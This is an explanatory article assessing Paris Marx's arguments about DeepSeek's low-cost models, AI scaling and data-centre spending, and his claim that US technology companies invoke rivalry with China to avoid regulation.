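# Paris Marx on DeepSeek and the US–China AI race narrative

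## Who is Paris Marx, and what happened in January 2025?

Paris Marx is a Canadian technology journalist and critic who writes the newsletter *Disconnect* and hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. Most of his work is about the power of the large US technology companies. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few people outside the field had heard of, released an artificial intelligence (AI) model that came close to the best American ones and seemed to have cost far less to make. US technology shares fell sharply. Marx argued that DeepSeek had undercut Silicon Valley's case for spending ever more on computing power. The episode was also relevant to an argument he had made since at least 2023, that US technology companies use fear of China to protect their own position.

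### Marx's work and outlook

Marx grew up in St. John's, Newfoundland, and earned a master's degree in urban geography at McGill University in Montreal, where he studied Silicon Valley's influence on transport. He began writing about technology in 2015. His first book, *Road to Nowhere* (2022), expanded on his McGill research and disputed the tech industry's promises about electric cars, ride-hailing apps and self-driving vehicles. He started the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* in April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown. He describes it on its website as a left-wing show inspired by the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Each week he interviews a guest about some part of the tech industry. The progressive US magazine *The Nation* publishes the show.

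Data centres became Marx's main subject well before DeepSeek made the news. In October 2024 the podcast ran *Data Vampires*, a four-part series on the huge computing facilities that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were building around the world. One episode covered communities in Ireland, Spain and Chile that objected to how much water and electricity these buildings use. Another dealt with the energy demands of generative AI (systems that produce text and images) and the ambitions of Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. In *Data Vampires Redux*, Marx traces his second book, *Hyperscale* (October 2026), back to that series. From November 2024 to July 2025 he also hosted a weekly news podcast, System Crash, with the US technology journalist Brian Merchant.

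All of this work starts from the view that technology is inseparable from politics and ownership. In the founding essay of Disconnect, Marx argues that business owners adopt new technology to raise their profits and, perhaps more importantly, their power. He draws on historian of technology David F. Noble's point that technical development follows no fixed path, so someone always chooses one version over another.

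His example is Uber. Moving taxi dispatch onto a phone app was no great invention, he writes, and collectives of drivers could have run such an app and set their own rates. Venture capitalists would not have funded that version, but they did fund one that gave management more control over drivers, which Uber then presented as progress.

Marx doesn't oppose technology as such. He told The Breach, a Canadian news outlet, that medicines and electricity had helped people live longer and better lives, and that progress requires "technology linked with politics". In *The false narrative of a good Silicon Valley*, a 2025 interview by Bao-My Nguyen for the German site netzpolitik.org, he called on governments to fund platforms that put the public interest ahead of shareholder value. The technology investor Jason Calacanis has called him "far, far too cynical", and Marx includes the quote among the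 endorsements for his newsletter.

Marx had spent the previous autumn arguing that the data centre boom served its builders, and DeepSeek's success suited his argument very well. That is a reason to check the argument against the evidence, though it doesn't suggest he is wrong.

### DeepSeek's releases and the Stargate announcement

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng, an engineer from Guangdong, co-founded in 2016 to trade shares by algorithm. The fund built large computing facilities for this trading. In July 2023, Liang founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou to do AI research. High-Flyer owns and funds the company.

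The company's main products are language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. To train one, thousands of specialised chips process a vast body of text for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the next word well. Training is a large cost that comes before the model answers any questions. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, and its cost grows with every question.

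Chinese companies had to do this work under US export controls, which come up throughout the debate about DeepSeek. In October 2022, the US government began restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls are based on the idea that a country without the best chips will struggle to build the best models. According to *DeepSeek's Disruption*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, Washington's whole AI strategy had depended on controlling access to advanced chips and computing power.

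In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, and published a strikingly low estimate of its training cost. Specialists took notice, but the release did not move the markets.

On 20 January 2025 the company released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and it often checks or abandons some of them along the way. Developers get this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed "on par with OpenAI-o1".

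Reasoning models also shift some spending from training to inference, because their intermediate working takes computation each time somebody asks a question. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought that DeepSeek had exploited this trade-off between computing before a question and computing while answering it.

Unlike o1, R1 was available for anyone to download. OpenAI kept o1's parameters secret and sold access to the model over the internet, whereas DeepSeek published R1's parameters, also called weights, under the MIT licence, which lets people use, modify and resell them with almost no conditions. A model released this way is called an open-weight model. DeepSeek described R1 as "fully open-source", which slightly overstates its openness, since the company did not publish R1's training data. DeepSeek also released six smaller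 models that it had trained on R1's output, a technique called distillation. These models need much less hardware to run.

The other difference was price. Companies charge software developers for inference by the token, which is a word or fragment of a word. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens sent to o1 and $60 per million tokens it returned. DeepSeek's prices for R1 were $0.55 and $2.19. A job with a million tokens in each direction would cost $75 with o1 and $2.74 with R1, making o1 about 27 times as expensive. The gap in what the two companies spent on inference could have been much smaller, because DeepSeek may have accepted a thin margin or a loss, and OpenAI's price presumably included a healthy profit.

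The next day, 21 January, Altman announced Stargate at the White House with President Donald Trump, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Trump had taken office the day before. Stargate was a new company that would build AI infrastructure, chiefly data centres, in the United States. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) gave the intended investment as $500 billion over four years, with $100 billion to be deployed immediately. OpenAI wrote that the infrastructure would "secure American leadership in AI" and help to protect the national security of the United States and its allies.

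The $500 billion was an intended investment, not money already in hand. According to Just Security, a US law and policy journal, Son spoke at the White House of reaching it within five years, while OpenAI's statement gave four. The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

DeepSeek released a free chatbot app on 10 January. When the company later added R1, users got free access to a kind of model that OpenAI reserved mostly for paying subscribers. By 27 January, the app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

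### The market fall of 27 January

That Monday, shares in Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models, fell by 17%. Project Syndicate (2025) puts the loss in market value at $589 billion. No US company had ever lost so much in one day. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) noted that shares in other technology companies also fell sharply.

A free chatbot from Hangzhou could hurt Nvidia, a chip designer in California, because a share price reflects the profits that buyers expect. Nvidia's expected profits depended on a small group of very large customers, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, which were buying chips in the belief that each better model would need more of them than the last. This belief is the scaling claim, which holds that more computing power, more data and larger models reliably produce better AI, so spending must keep growing. Ed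 Zitron, a public relations executive and a fierce critic of the AI industry, wrote in Where's Your Ed At's *Deep Impact* that hundreds of billions of dollars of spending depended on it. If DeepSeek had matched a leading model with far fewer chips, Nvidia's customers might decide that they had ordered too many, and chip sales would fall short of expectations.

The link between cheap training and weak chip sales is less certain than the size of the fall suggests, because it assumes that total demand for AI stays about the same. A cheaper model may attract many more users, and serving them takes chips. A reasoning model also needs more computation for each answer than an ordinary one. Investors were revising a guess about future chip orders, which they could revise again.

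The timing is also odd. When the shares fell, R1 had been available for a week and DeepSeek's estimate of V3's training cost had been public for a month. The change over the weekend was in attention rather than technology, as DeepSeek's app climbed Apple's chart and investors who did not read technical reports heard of the company for the first time.

In *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a memo for the French Institute of International Relations, Pajot (2025) judged that DeepSeek had significantly optimised existing technology but had not revolutionised it, and that doubts remained about the company's figures. Pajot still thought the episode gave good reason to question an economic model that relied solely on a race for computing power. This view is more cautious than investors' reaction on 27 January, and probably sounder.

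### The "Sputnik moment"

On Sunday 26 January, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote on the social network X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", and the phrase caught on. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, alarming Americans who had assumed that their country led in technology. Within a year the US government had founded the space agency NASA and passed a law to fund more teaching of science and mathematics. The comparison therefore casts a foreign achievement as a national defeat and implies that the state should respond with money and urgency. Andreessen's firm had large investments in AI and stood to gain from such a response, though that does not make the comparison false.

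In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, the writer Kenan Malik (2025) rejected the Sputnik analogy, arguing that it revealed less about DeepSeek than about American neuroses. One difference supports his view. The Soviet Union did not share its rocket designs, while DeepSeek gave R1 to anyone with the hardware to run it, including American companies, which makes it harder to cast DeepSeek as an opponent in a race. But the analogy has some merit, because Sputnik alarmed Americans mainly by what it implied about Soviet abilities in general, and R1 did show that a Chinese laboratory could come close to the leading US companies despite the export controls.

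Marx responded within the week. Writing in Disconnect, he set R1 and its estimated training cost of $5.6 million against the Stargate announcement of a few days before, and suggested that the American companies' building plans "might all be up in the air". On 31 January he and Merchant took up the subject on their podcast with Zitron as their guest, under the title *Did a Chinese Startup just Burst the AI Bubble?*

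OpenAI had claimed in its statement on Stargate that the future of AI required half a trillion dollars of infrastructure, and that the United States had to build it to stay ahead. Marx's reaction raises the questions of whether better AI needs computing power on anything like that scale, and who gains when companies and governments describe AI development as a race between the United States and China.

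## What did Marx say DeepSeek showed about scale, and has it held up?

Only the opening of Marx's essay in Disconnect is free to read. In it, he described a Silicon Valley narrative in which "bigger models would inevitably deliver better outcomes" and the pursuit of them justified burning more fossil fuels and threatening the power grid. He argued that the models were no longer improving as promised, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were struggling "even with greater scale". DeepSeek had built a competitive model for an estimated $5.6 million, compared with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. He therefore thought that Stargate, and the tens of billions of dollars that Microsoft, Meta and others planned to spend on data centres, might be in doubt.

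According to the description of the System Crash episode from the same week, Zitron would explain why DeepSeek's work "completely upends the assumptions" behind the US boom. That is bolder than Marx's own "might", but it is promotional copy for a guest's argument, so Marx's wording is the better guide to what he was claiming.

The companies' view of scale was more complicated than Marx's summary. Altman told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that the era of "giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways (Fortune, 2023). He was talking about the number of parameters. A company can hold that number steady and still use far more computing power by training on more data or having the model reason for longer. OpenAI could therefore want Stargate without believing in ever-bigger models, though it had to believe in using ever more computing power.

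Marx's claim that the companies were struggling to improve their models was better supported. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that all three companies were getting disappointing returns from their newest and most expensive models.

### What the $5.6 million covers

The figure comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and is the training cost of V3, not R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's best chip that the company had slowed down to comply with US export controls. The main training run took 2.664 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours comes to $5.576 million.

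DeepSeek disclosed that the sum excludes the cost of earlier research and of trial runs that tested the design and the data. It also leaves out wages and the purchase of the chips. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, not counting the servers and cables to connect them.

The sum doesn't include the extra training that turned V3 into R1 either. DeepSeek published the cost of that training only in September 2025, when *Nature* printed the R1 paper. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts it at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, more than two-thirds of which went on R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner. This came on top of about $6 million for the underlying model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made clear, although headlines gave R1's cost as $294,000. Adding the extra training to V3's cost gives $5.87 million.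 Marx had given V3's cost as R1's, so his figure was about 5% too low.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, checked DeepSeek's reported cost and found no evidence that the company had hidden its real costs, as some people suspected. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. It has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active at a time. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so with 14.8 trillion tokens the run needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's chips could have done that in the stated time at only 23% of their theoretical speed, and Epoch AI concluded that the run looked, if anything, expensive.

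The GPT-4 figure is much vaguer. Altman put the cost at "more than" $100 million, according to Fortune (2024), while CTV News reported that he said "much more". OpenAI has never published a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether he was counting failed runs, experiments or salaries. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the costs from the hardware used. It puts the final run at $40 million, including electricity and the value the chips lost while OpenAI was using them, and the cost of buying the hardware at $800 million.

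| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| V3, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | $5.6 million | Final training at an assumed rental price |
| R1's extra training, *DeepSeek-R1* | $0.3 million | Reinforcement learning and preparing data, at the same rental price |
| GPT-4, Altman | More than $100 million | Unknown |
| GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues | $40 million | Final run, counting wear on the hardware and energy |
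| GPT-4's hardware, Cottier and colleagues | $800 million | Buying the equipment |

DeepSeek's cost figure is based on rental prices, so a fair comparison should use them too. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as those from their own method, which would put GPT-4 near $80 million. That makes the ratio about fourteen to one, not far from the eighteen to one that Marx's figures imply.

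A bigger weakness is the choice of GPT-4 as the comparison. OpenAI released it in March 2023, 21 months before V3, and the cost of reaching any given level of ability fell for everyone in that time. R1's real rival was o1, but OpenAI has not disclosed what o1 cost to train. Models from 2024 make better comparisons. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on superior chips and performed no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). V3 itself took about one-eleventh as many hours.

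The cost gap is smaller when V3 is compared with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it roughly matched in DeepSeek's own tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which suggests a ratio closer to five to one. Amodei was a competitor arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reason to play DeepSeek down. Even so, the saving looks more like a large step along an existing trend than a break from it.

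Developing a model from scratch costs even more. Cottier and colleagues estimated that all the computing behind a model, including experiments and failures, costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final run. If DeepSeek was typical, its computing bill for R1 was between $7 million and $23 million, plus salaries. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted other estimates of V3's full cost, ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The highest presumably include the purchase of chips that DeepSeek went on using for other things.

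Marx's word "competitive" was fair. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for US high-school students, against 79.2% for o1. R1 did much worse on short factual questions, with 30.1% against 47.0%. Epoch AI found o1 ahead on six of the eleven measures on which both models had scores. It thought o1 was probably a little better overall, since companies tend to publish the tests that suit them.

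### Whether better AI needs more computing power

DeepSeek gave strong evidence that more computing power does not by itself produce a better model. Meta used far more of it to train Llama 3.1 405B, which was no better than DeepSeek's V3. A smaller Meta model, Llama 3 70B, took about twice as much computation as V3 and did significantly worse. Epoch AI attributed this to DeepSeek's better design. Few people in the industry would have disagreed that computing power alone is not enough, and Altman had said something similar in 2023.

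DeepSeek is much weaker evidence that scale is unnecessary. V3 was a huge model, trained on trillions of words with chips that few organisations could afford. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tested it against the standard scaling laws, equations that relate a model's performance to its size, training data and training computation. The equations predicted that training would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported, and the paper concluded that V3's design does not "somehow evade previous scaling laws".

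A better design lets a company reach the same ability with less computing. Extra computing still helps, though, so a rival that copies the design and has ten times as many chips should still come out ahead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, seems to have agreed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as complaining that his problem had never been money, but the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

Later evidence supports Marx more on efficiency than on stagnation. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. A company that spends heavily to reach a certain level of ability can therefore expect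 others to reach it cheaply soon afterwards, which is a serious problem if it hopes to earn the money back.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper that made scaling laws for language models famous, has gone further. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that recent growth in what models can do has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more chips. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. This is good evidence for Marx because it comes from inside a company that buys enormous amounts of computing. But 10²⁶ is still about 30 times what V3 used, and researchers need chips to find better methods. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

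Spending on the largest training runs has kept rising, though apparently more slowly than before. Cottier and colleagues had found costs growing 2.4-fold a year, which would have raised them about eighteenfold between GPT-4's release and July 2026. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, drawn from Epoch AI's database, shows a roughly tenfold increase. The estimates are uncertain and cover only some models, so the slowdown may not be real.

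AI has kept improving since the reports of late 2024 that seemed to describe a stall. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at that time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The companies had been struggling with one way of using computing power, making the initial training run bigger, and they found others, including the long reasoning that R1 relied on.

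The progress of Chinese companies has also been mixed. R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Scientific American, and the best open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese, though they remain some months behind the strongest American models. Efficient methods have kept Chinese developers close with fewer good chips, but China is also trying to build more computing capacity.

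### What happened to the spending

The Straits Times' *Data centre euphoria starts to ebb after DeepSeek's emergence* (2025) reported in early February that the market fall had left some investors rethinking the "credit frenzy" around AI. The large technology companies still increased their spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of $52.5 billion for 2024 and $91.4 billion for 2025, and in February 2026 it forecast between $175 billion and $185 billion for the year. Meta's spending rose from $39.2 billion to $72.2 billion, with a forecast of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. Not all of this is for AI, but AI accounts for most of the growth. Even the low ends of the two forecasts add up to more than three times what the two companies spent in 2024.

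Stargate went ahead too, at least in part. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already running some training and inference, and it named five more sites in the United States. Planned capacity was then nearly 7 of the 10 gigawatts OpenAI had promised for $500 billion, though most of it had not been built.

A month earlier, Altman had told reporters to expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centres before long. According to Fortune (2025), he also said the company had better models than GPT-5, its newest at the time, but lacked the capacity to offer them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) assessed that by June 2026 the cluster Amazon had built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, appeared to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined.

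So the plans that Marx thought might be in doubt got bigger. That counts against his forecast, but it doesn't show that the companies were right to spend the money. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* argues that the build-out rests on projected demand "detached from demonstrated need", and cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the build-out would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to be profitable. If that revenue never comes, Marx's doubts about the spending will look premature rather than wrong.

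### How cheaper models can raise demand

Executives responded to DeepSeek within days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using in many more places.

The same thing can happen with computing. Suppose a chatbot answers 1 million questions a day and each answer takes 10 units of computing, or 10 million units in all. A new model then cuts this to 2 units an answer. If the lower price brings in 3 million questions a day, the total falls to 6 million units and some chips sit idle. If it brings in 8 million, the total rises to 16 million and the company has to buy more chips. The break-even point is 5 million questions, because each answer takes a fifth as much computing as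 before. Reasoning models lower the break-even point. If the new model reasons for three times as long and so needs 6 units an answer, the break-even point falls to about 1.7 million questions.

Use may not grow fast enough. The rise in spending since 2025 fits Nadella's argument, but companies also build ahead of demand and because their rivals are building. Altman's remark about models that OpenAI couldn't offer is more direct evidence of a shortage, although he made it while trying to raise money for data centres.

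In a mid-2025 interview for the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Marx said it was still unclear how much DeepSeek had improved efficiency. He thought Microsoft and Nvidia had little to fear either way, because they would sell more computing if models stayed inefficient and expected more people to use models if they became efficient. He now thought the data-centre boom might slow for a while but would not stop. This forecast differs from the one in his January essay and has held up much better.

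### The case that does not depend on DeepSeek

The later forecast was closer to what Marx had argued before R1. In February 2024 he published an essay calling for an end to the data-centre boom, which the New Zealand magazine *North & South* reprinted the following month. In *Power Hungry*, Marx (2024) argued that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell computing as a service and therefore profit when everything people do requires more computing, and that many in the industry treat more computation as progress in itself. The number of data centres of the largest type worldwide rose from 597 at the end of 2020 to 926 by mid-2023, and analysts expected another 427. If those incentives drive the building, a cheaper model from China was unlikely to stop it.

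In that essay, Marx questioned whether the build-out is worth the burden it places on everyone else. He put the question this way in the abstract for his talk *The Backlash to the AI-Fueled Data Center Boom*: "How much computation do we actually need to build a better world?" Technical results can't settle that, because someone could accept every scaling law and still think that a better chatbot is a poor reason to build a gas plant. Someone could also believe that the companies waste a great deal of computing but that the benefits of AI justify it.

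Data centres' demand for electricity has grown since he wrote. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas-fired power plants for a single Meta data centre, according to New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026). A complex planned for rural Utah would use about 9 gigawatts at full capacity, twice what the whole state uses now, according to Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*.

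The benefits have grown as well, and Marx gave them little weight in his 2024 essay. He wrote that greater demand for computation does not necessarily bring any tangible benefit. That was easier to believe of the chatbots of that time than of systems that can complete two-fifths of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. He could reply that the ability to do paid work mostly benefits whoever owns the system, but the price of training V3 has little bearing on that dispute about who gains from AI.

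## How does Marx think US technology companies use fear of China?

Technology executives often answer the question of who gains from AI by warning that Chinese companies will build the most powerful systems first if American ones do not. Marx thinks this answer benefits their companies more than the public. He explained why well before most people had heard of DeepSeek, mainly in two recordings. In *What the US-China Divide Means for Tech*, an episode of Tech Won't Save Us from early 2023, he interviewed Louise Matsakis, a technology reporter then at the news site Semafor. In 2024 dorftv, an Austrian community television station, recorded his talk on the history of Silicon Valley. President Joe Biden had by then signed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it.

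### From antitrust trouble to a foreign threat

In the 2024 talk, Marx said that journalists and governments had treated the founders of the big technology companies very well for most of two decades. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people expected these companies to revive the economy, so regulators mostly left them alone. That changed around 2018, when workers and users protested and politicians in the United States and Europe began to talk about breaking the companies up under antitrust law, which limits monopolies. Founders also faced questions in Congress and in court.

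According to Marx, US technology companies protected themselves by moving closer to the political right, which offered lower taxes and lighter regulation, and by looking for a threat that would seem bigger than their own power. China suited this purpose because the threat was partly real. Its technology companies had begun to compete with American ones, and its government was challenging US influence in Asia. If China was the main danger, the United States needed its largest companies in order to keep up, and breaking them up would look like helping China. Marx summed up their message to Washington as "We are your American champions". The usual term is national champion, a company that a state protects or favours because officials think it serves the national interest.

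Marx's main example is a dispute between two well-known figures in Silicon Valley. In 2019 Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, attacked Google for working with China on technology he considered military. The next year Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, agreed in an article that China was a threat. Marx described the article as a kind of response to Thiel, and concluded that the right and the centre of Silicon Valley had found a position that suited both. The example is weaker than he suggests, at least on Thiel's side. Thiel sat on Facebook's board and Palantir sold software to the US military, so he was attacking a competitor rather than protecting the industry as a whole.

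Better evidence comes from April 2018, when an Associated Press photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing. If senators asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to reply that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. Schmidt made a similar argument about AI in 2023, when he opposed a pause in its development. Marx responded in Disconnect that China was "the latest argument they can use to evade regulation". Andreessen went further the same year in an essay against safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the essay.

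These cases show that executives used the argument, but not that antitrust trouble led them to use it. In Jacobin's *The TikTok Ban Isn’t About National Security* (2023), Marx wrote that it was "no coincidence" that executives had become more vocal about China as the pressure on them grew. Matsakis gave a different explanation, which was that US companies had less to lose by criticising China once they accepted that it would not let them in. Until then, they had courted its government for years, and Zuckerberg had gone jogging in Beijing. Her account also explains why companies that do a lot of business in China, such as Apple and Nvidia, have been less keen on confrontation.

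The political economist Nick Srnicek, whose work Public Seminar (2026) reviewed, offers a third explanation, which is that AI companies now need land, water, minerals and electricity on a scale they can get only with the state's help. This explanation fits the years since ChatGPT better than 2018. All three explanations could be true, and executives could also believe what they say about China.

### Huawei, TikTok and the comparison with Japan

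By the time of the talk, the US government had acted against Chinese technology several times. Trump's first administration kept Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, out of US 5G networks and pressed allies to do the same. In August 2020 it launched the Clean Network, a plan for friendly countries to shut out Chinese network parts, phones and apps. Biden's administration dropped the name, which Marx considers racist, but kept most of the policy and added the export controls on chips and the TikTok law.

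Marx argued in Jacobin that American officials had for decades told other countries that restricting foreign internet services was an attack on free speech. He said they changed their minds when TikTok, a Chinese app, became popular enough to threaten Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, had funded a campaign against TikTok. Marx added that the Chinese government could get data about Americans from commercial brokers without TikTok. Matsakis pointed out that about 19 states had banned TikTok from government devices, while politicians ignored Temu and Shein, two Chinese shopping apps with millions of American users. Congress still had not passed a national privacy law.

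These are good arguments about privacy but less convincing ones about influence, because a privacy law would not stop a government from pressing ByteDance to change which videos people see. Marx opposed the ban but was open to rules for recommendation algorithms on every platform, which would address part of this problem.

In both recordings Marx compared the campaign against Chinese technology with the 1980s, when Japanese companies were selling cheaper chips and cars in the United States. He said in the talk that President Ronald Reagan, despite his belief in free markets, put high tariffs on these products until Japan agreed to minimum prices and quotas. In fact, the agreements came first. Japan agreed to limit its car exports in 1981 and to stop selling chips so cheaply in 1986, and Reagan imposed tariffs on Japanese electronics in 1987 because he thought Japan had broken the chip agreement.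 This doesn't change Marx's main point that a government that preached free trade protected its technology companies when a foreign rival began to beat them.

However, Japan was an American ally with US troops on its soil, while China is a nuclear-armed rival that claims Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. The Japanese case is good evidence that Washington will protect US industry without a military reason, but not that it lacks one now.

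### Why Washington goes along

Marx thinks American officials respond to pressure from companies but also have their own reason to protect Silicon Valley, because the worldwide use of its platforms gives the US government power.

He traces this to a 1989 speech by Al Gore, then a senator, who predicted that the country that made the fullest use of advanced computing would probably dominate the next century. In 1995 the US government privatized the internet. American companies had a head start and easy access to Wall Street money, so they reached many foreign markets before local competitors could grow, and US trade negotiators pressed other countries not to regulate them heavily. Profits and data flowed back to the United States. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that US agencies were using the companies' data to spy abroad.

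If Marx is right, Chinese technology threatens this arrangement even when it is no worse than American technology. In a June 2025 essay for Disconnect, he quoted Yangyang Cheng, a research scholar at Yale Law School, who wrote that claims that China could use Huawei's equipment as a weapon "reflected capabilities Washington already possessed and wished to monopolize". Marx also noted that the United States was happy to share advanced technology with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. One of Stargate's first investors came from Abu Dhabi. These ties make it hard to present the contest as one between democratic and authoritarian technology.

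Marx concluded in his talk that the US government would not rein in Silicon Valley, because doing so would reduce its own power. That claim is too strong, since the government brought antitrust cases against Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple between 2020 and 2024. He had made a more defensible claim in April 2023, when he wrote that the United States finds it harder than the European Union does to regulate these companies because they are American.

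### Where Marx and Matsakis disagreed

Marx told Matsakis that there were legitimate concerns about China's human rights abuses and hostility towards Taiwan, but he thought the US government was using them to win support for policies with economic and geopolitical aims. Matsakis, who was also worried about China's growing power, suggested judging politicians' sincerity by whether they let more people claim asylum from Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. She saw no such policy. She also often asked people who wanted to beat China what winning would look like, and many had no answer.

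Marx and Matsakis disagreed about the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, including Google and Facebook. Marx compared it to the tariffs that Japan and South Korea had used to build up their car industries, because it gave Chinese companies time to grow until they could compete abroad. Matsakis replied that governments that block foreign apps are almost always trying to censor, whatever economic reasons they give. She thought countries should instead help local companies serve local needs. In Cambodia, for example, many people sent voice messages because typing in Khmer was difficult, which left an opening for a local competitor. She also feared that an American ban on TikTok would encourage other governments to block whatever they disliked.

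In Jacobin a few months later, Marx accepted that the Great Firewall was a tool of censorship but continued to call it "more importantly" a form of economic protectionism. The firewall may have helped Chinese companies even if Matsakis is right that the motive was censorship. Her objection still matters for anyone who wants to copy China. Chinese companies had hundreds of millions of users to serve behind the firewall, and most countries would get the censorship without a market of that size.

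### The argument after DeepSeek

In his 2024 talk, months before Andreessen compared DeepSeek to Sputnik, Marx said that military funding for technology declined after the Second World War until the United States found a new threat in the Soviet Union. He said the launch of Sputnik then brought another wave of money to Silicon Valley.

In early February 2025, days after the market fall, Marx argued in Disconnect that the industry's billionaires had spent several years presenting technology as a geopolitical issue to avoid accountability and make themselves central to any defence of American power. He discussed this with guests on his podcast, including Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, in March. The Nation's *AI Hype Enters Its Geopolitics Era* (2025) introduced their subject as AI's growing role as a "geopolitical football" while the companies' big promises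 failed to materialise.

In *The Geopolitical Fight Over Huawei*, a July episode with Cheng, Marx (2025) presented the US–China rivalry as a distraction from surveillance capitalism in both countries. Surveillance capitalism is the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour.

In his interview with Computer Says Maybe, Marx said he thought China had caught up because its government set a national goal for electric cars, provincial governments competed to build up local manufacturers, and more than a hundred companies fought for customers until the weaker ones began to fail. He rejected the common view that the government had simply created a few carmakers and heavily subsidized them. The Chinese government accepted that it would waste a lot of money, he said, while opponents in the United States treat a single failure, such as that of the solar company Solyndra, as proof that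 the state can't do anything.

Marx accepts that the United States is losing ground to China and thinks its own policies are speeding this up. He describes Trump's tariffs as "all stick and no carrot" and thinks cuts to science funding are destroying an old American strength.

### Digital sovereignty

Marx wants other countries to refuse both American and Chinese dominance. He calls this digital sovereignty, meaning that a country controls the technology it depends on. In a 2024 essay for Disconnect, he asked why anyone should have to choose between Amazon and Alibaba. He proposed an alliance of states that would regulate the large technology companies of both countries and pay for public alternatives.

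One model was the British Digital Cooperative, which the writer Dan Hind proposed in 2019. This public body would build social media, payment systems and office software, and would run local centres a little like libraries. National platforms would connect to one another so that people could still reach friends abroad. A Universal Internet Union, similar to the UN agency that coordinates international post, would manage the undersea cables.

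Trump's return to office made Marx more insistent. In February 2025 he called for strict rules, and if necessary bans, on some American products. That June he cited the case of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who lost his Microsoft email account after the United States moved to sanction him. *Why Canada needs to build a public cloud* applies the idea to Marx's own country.

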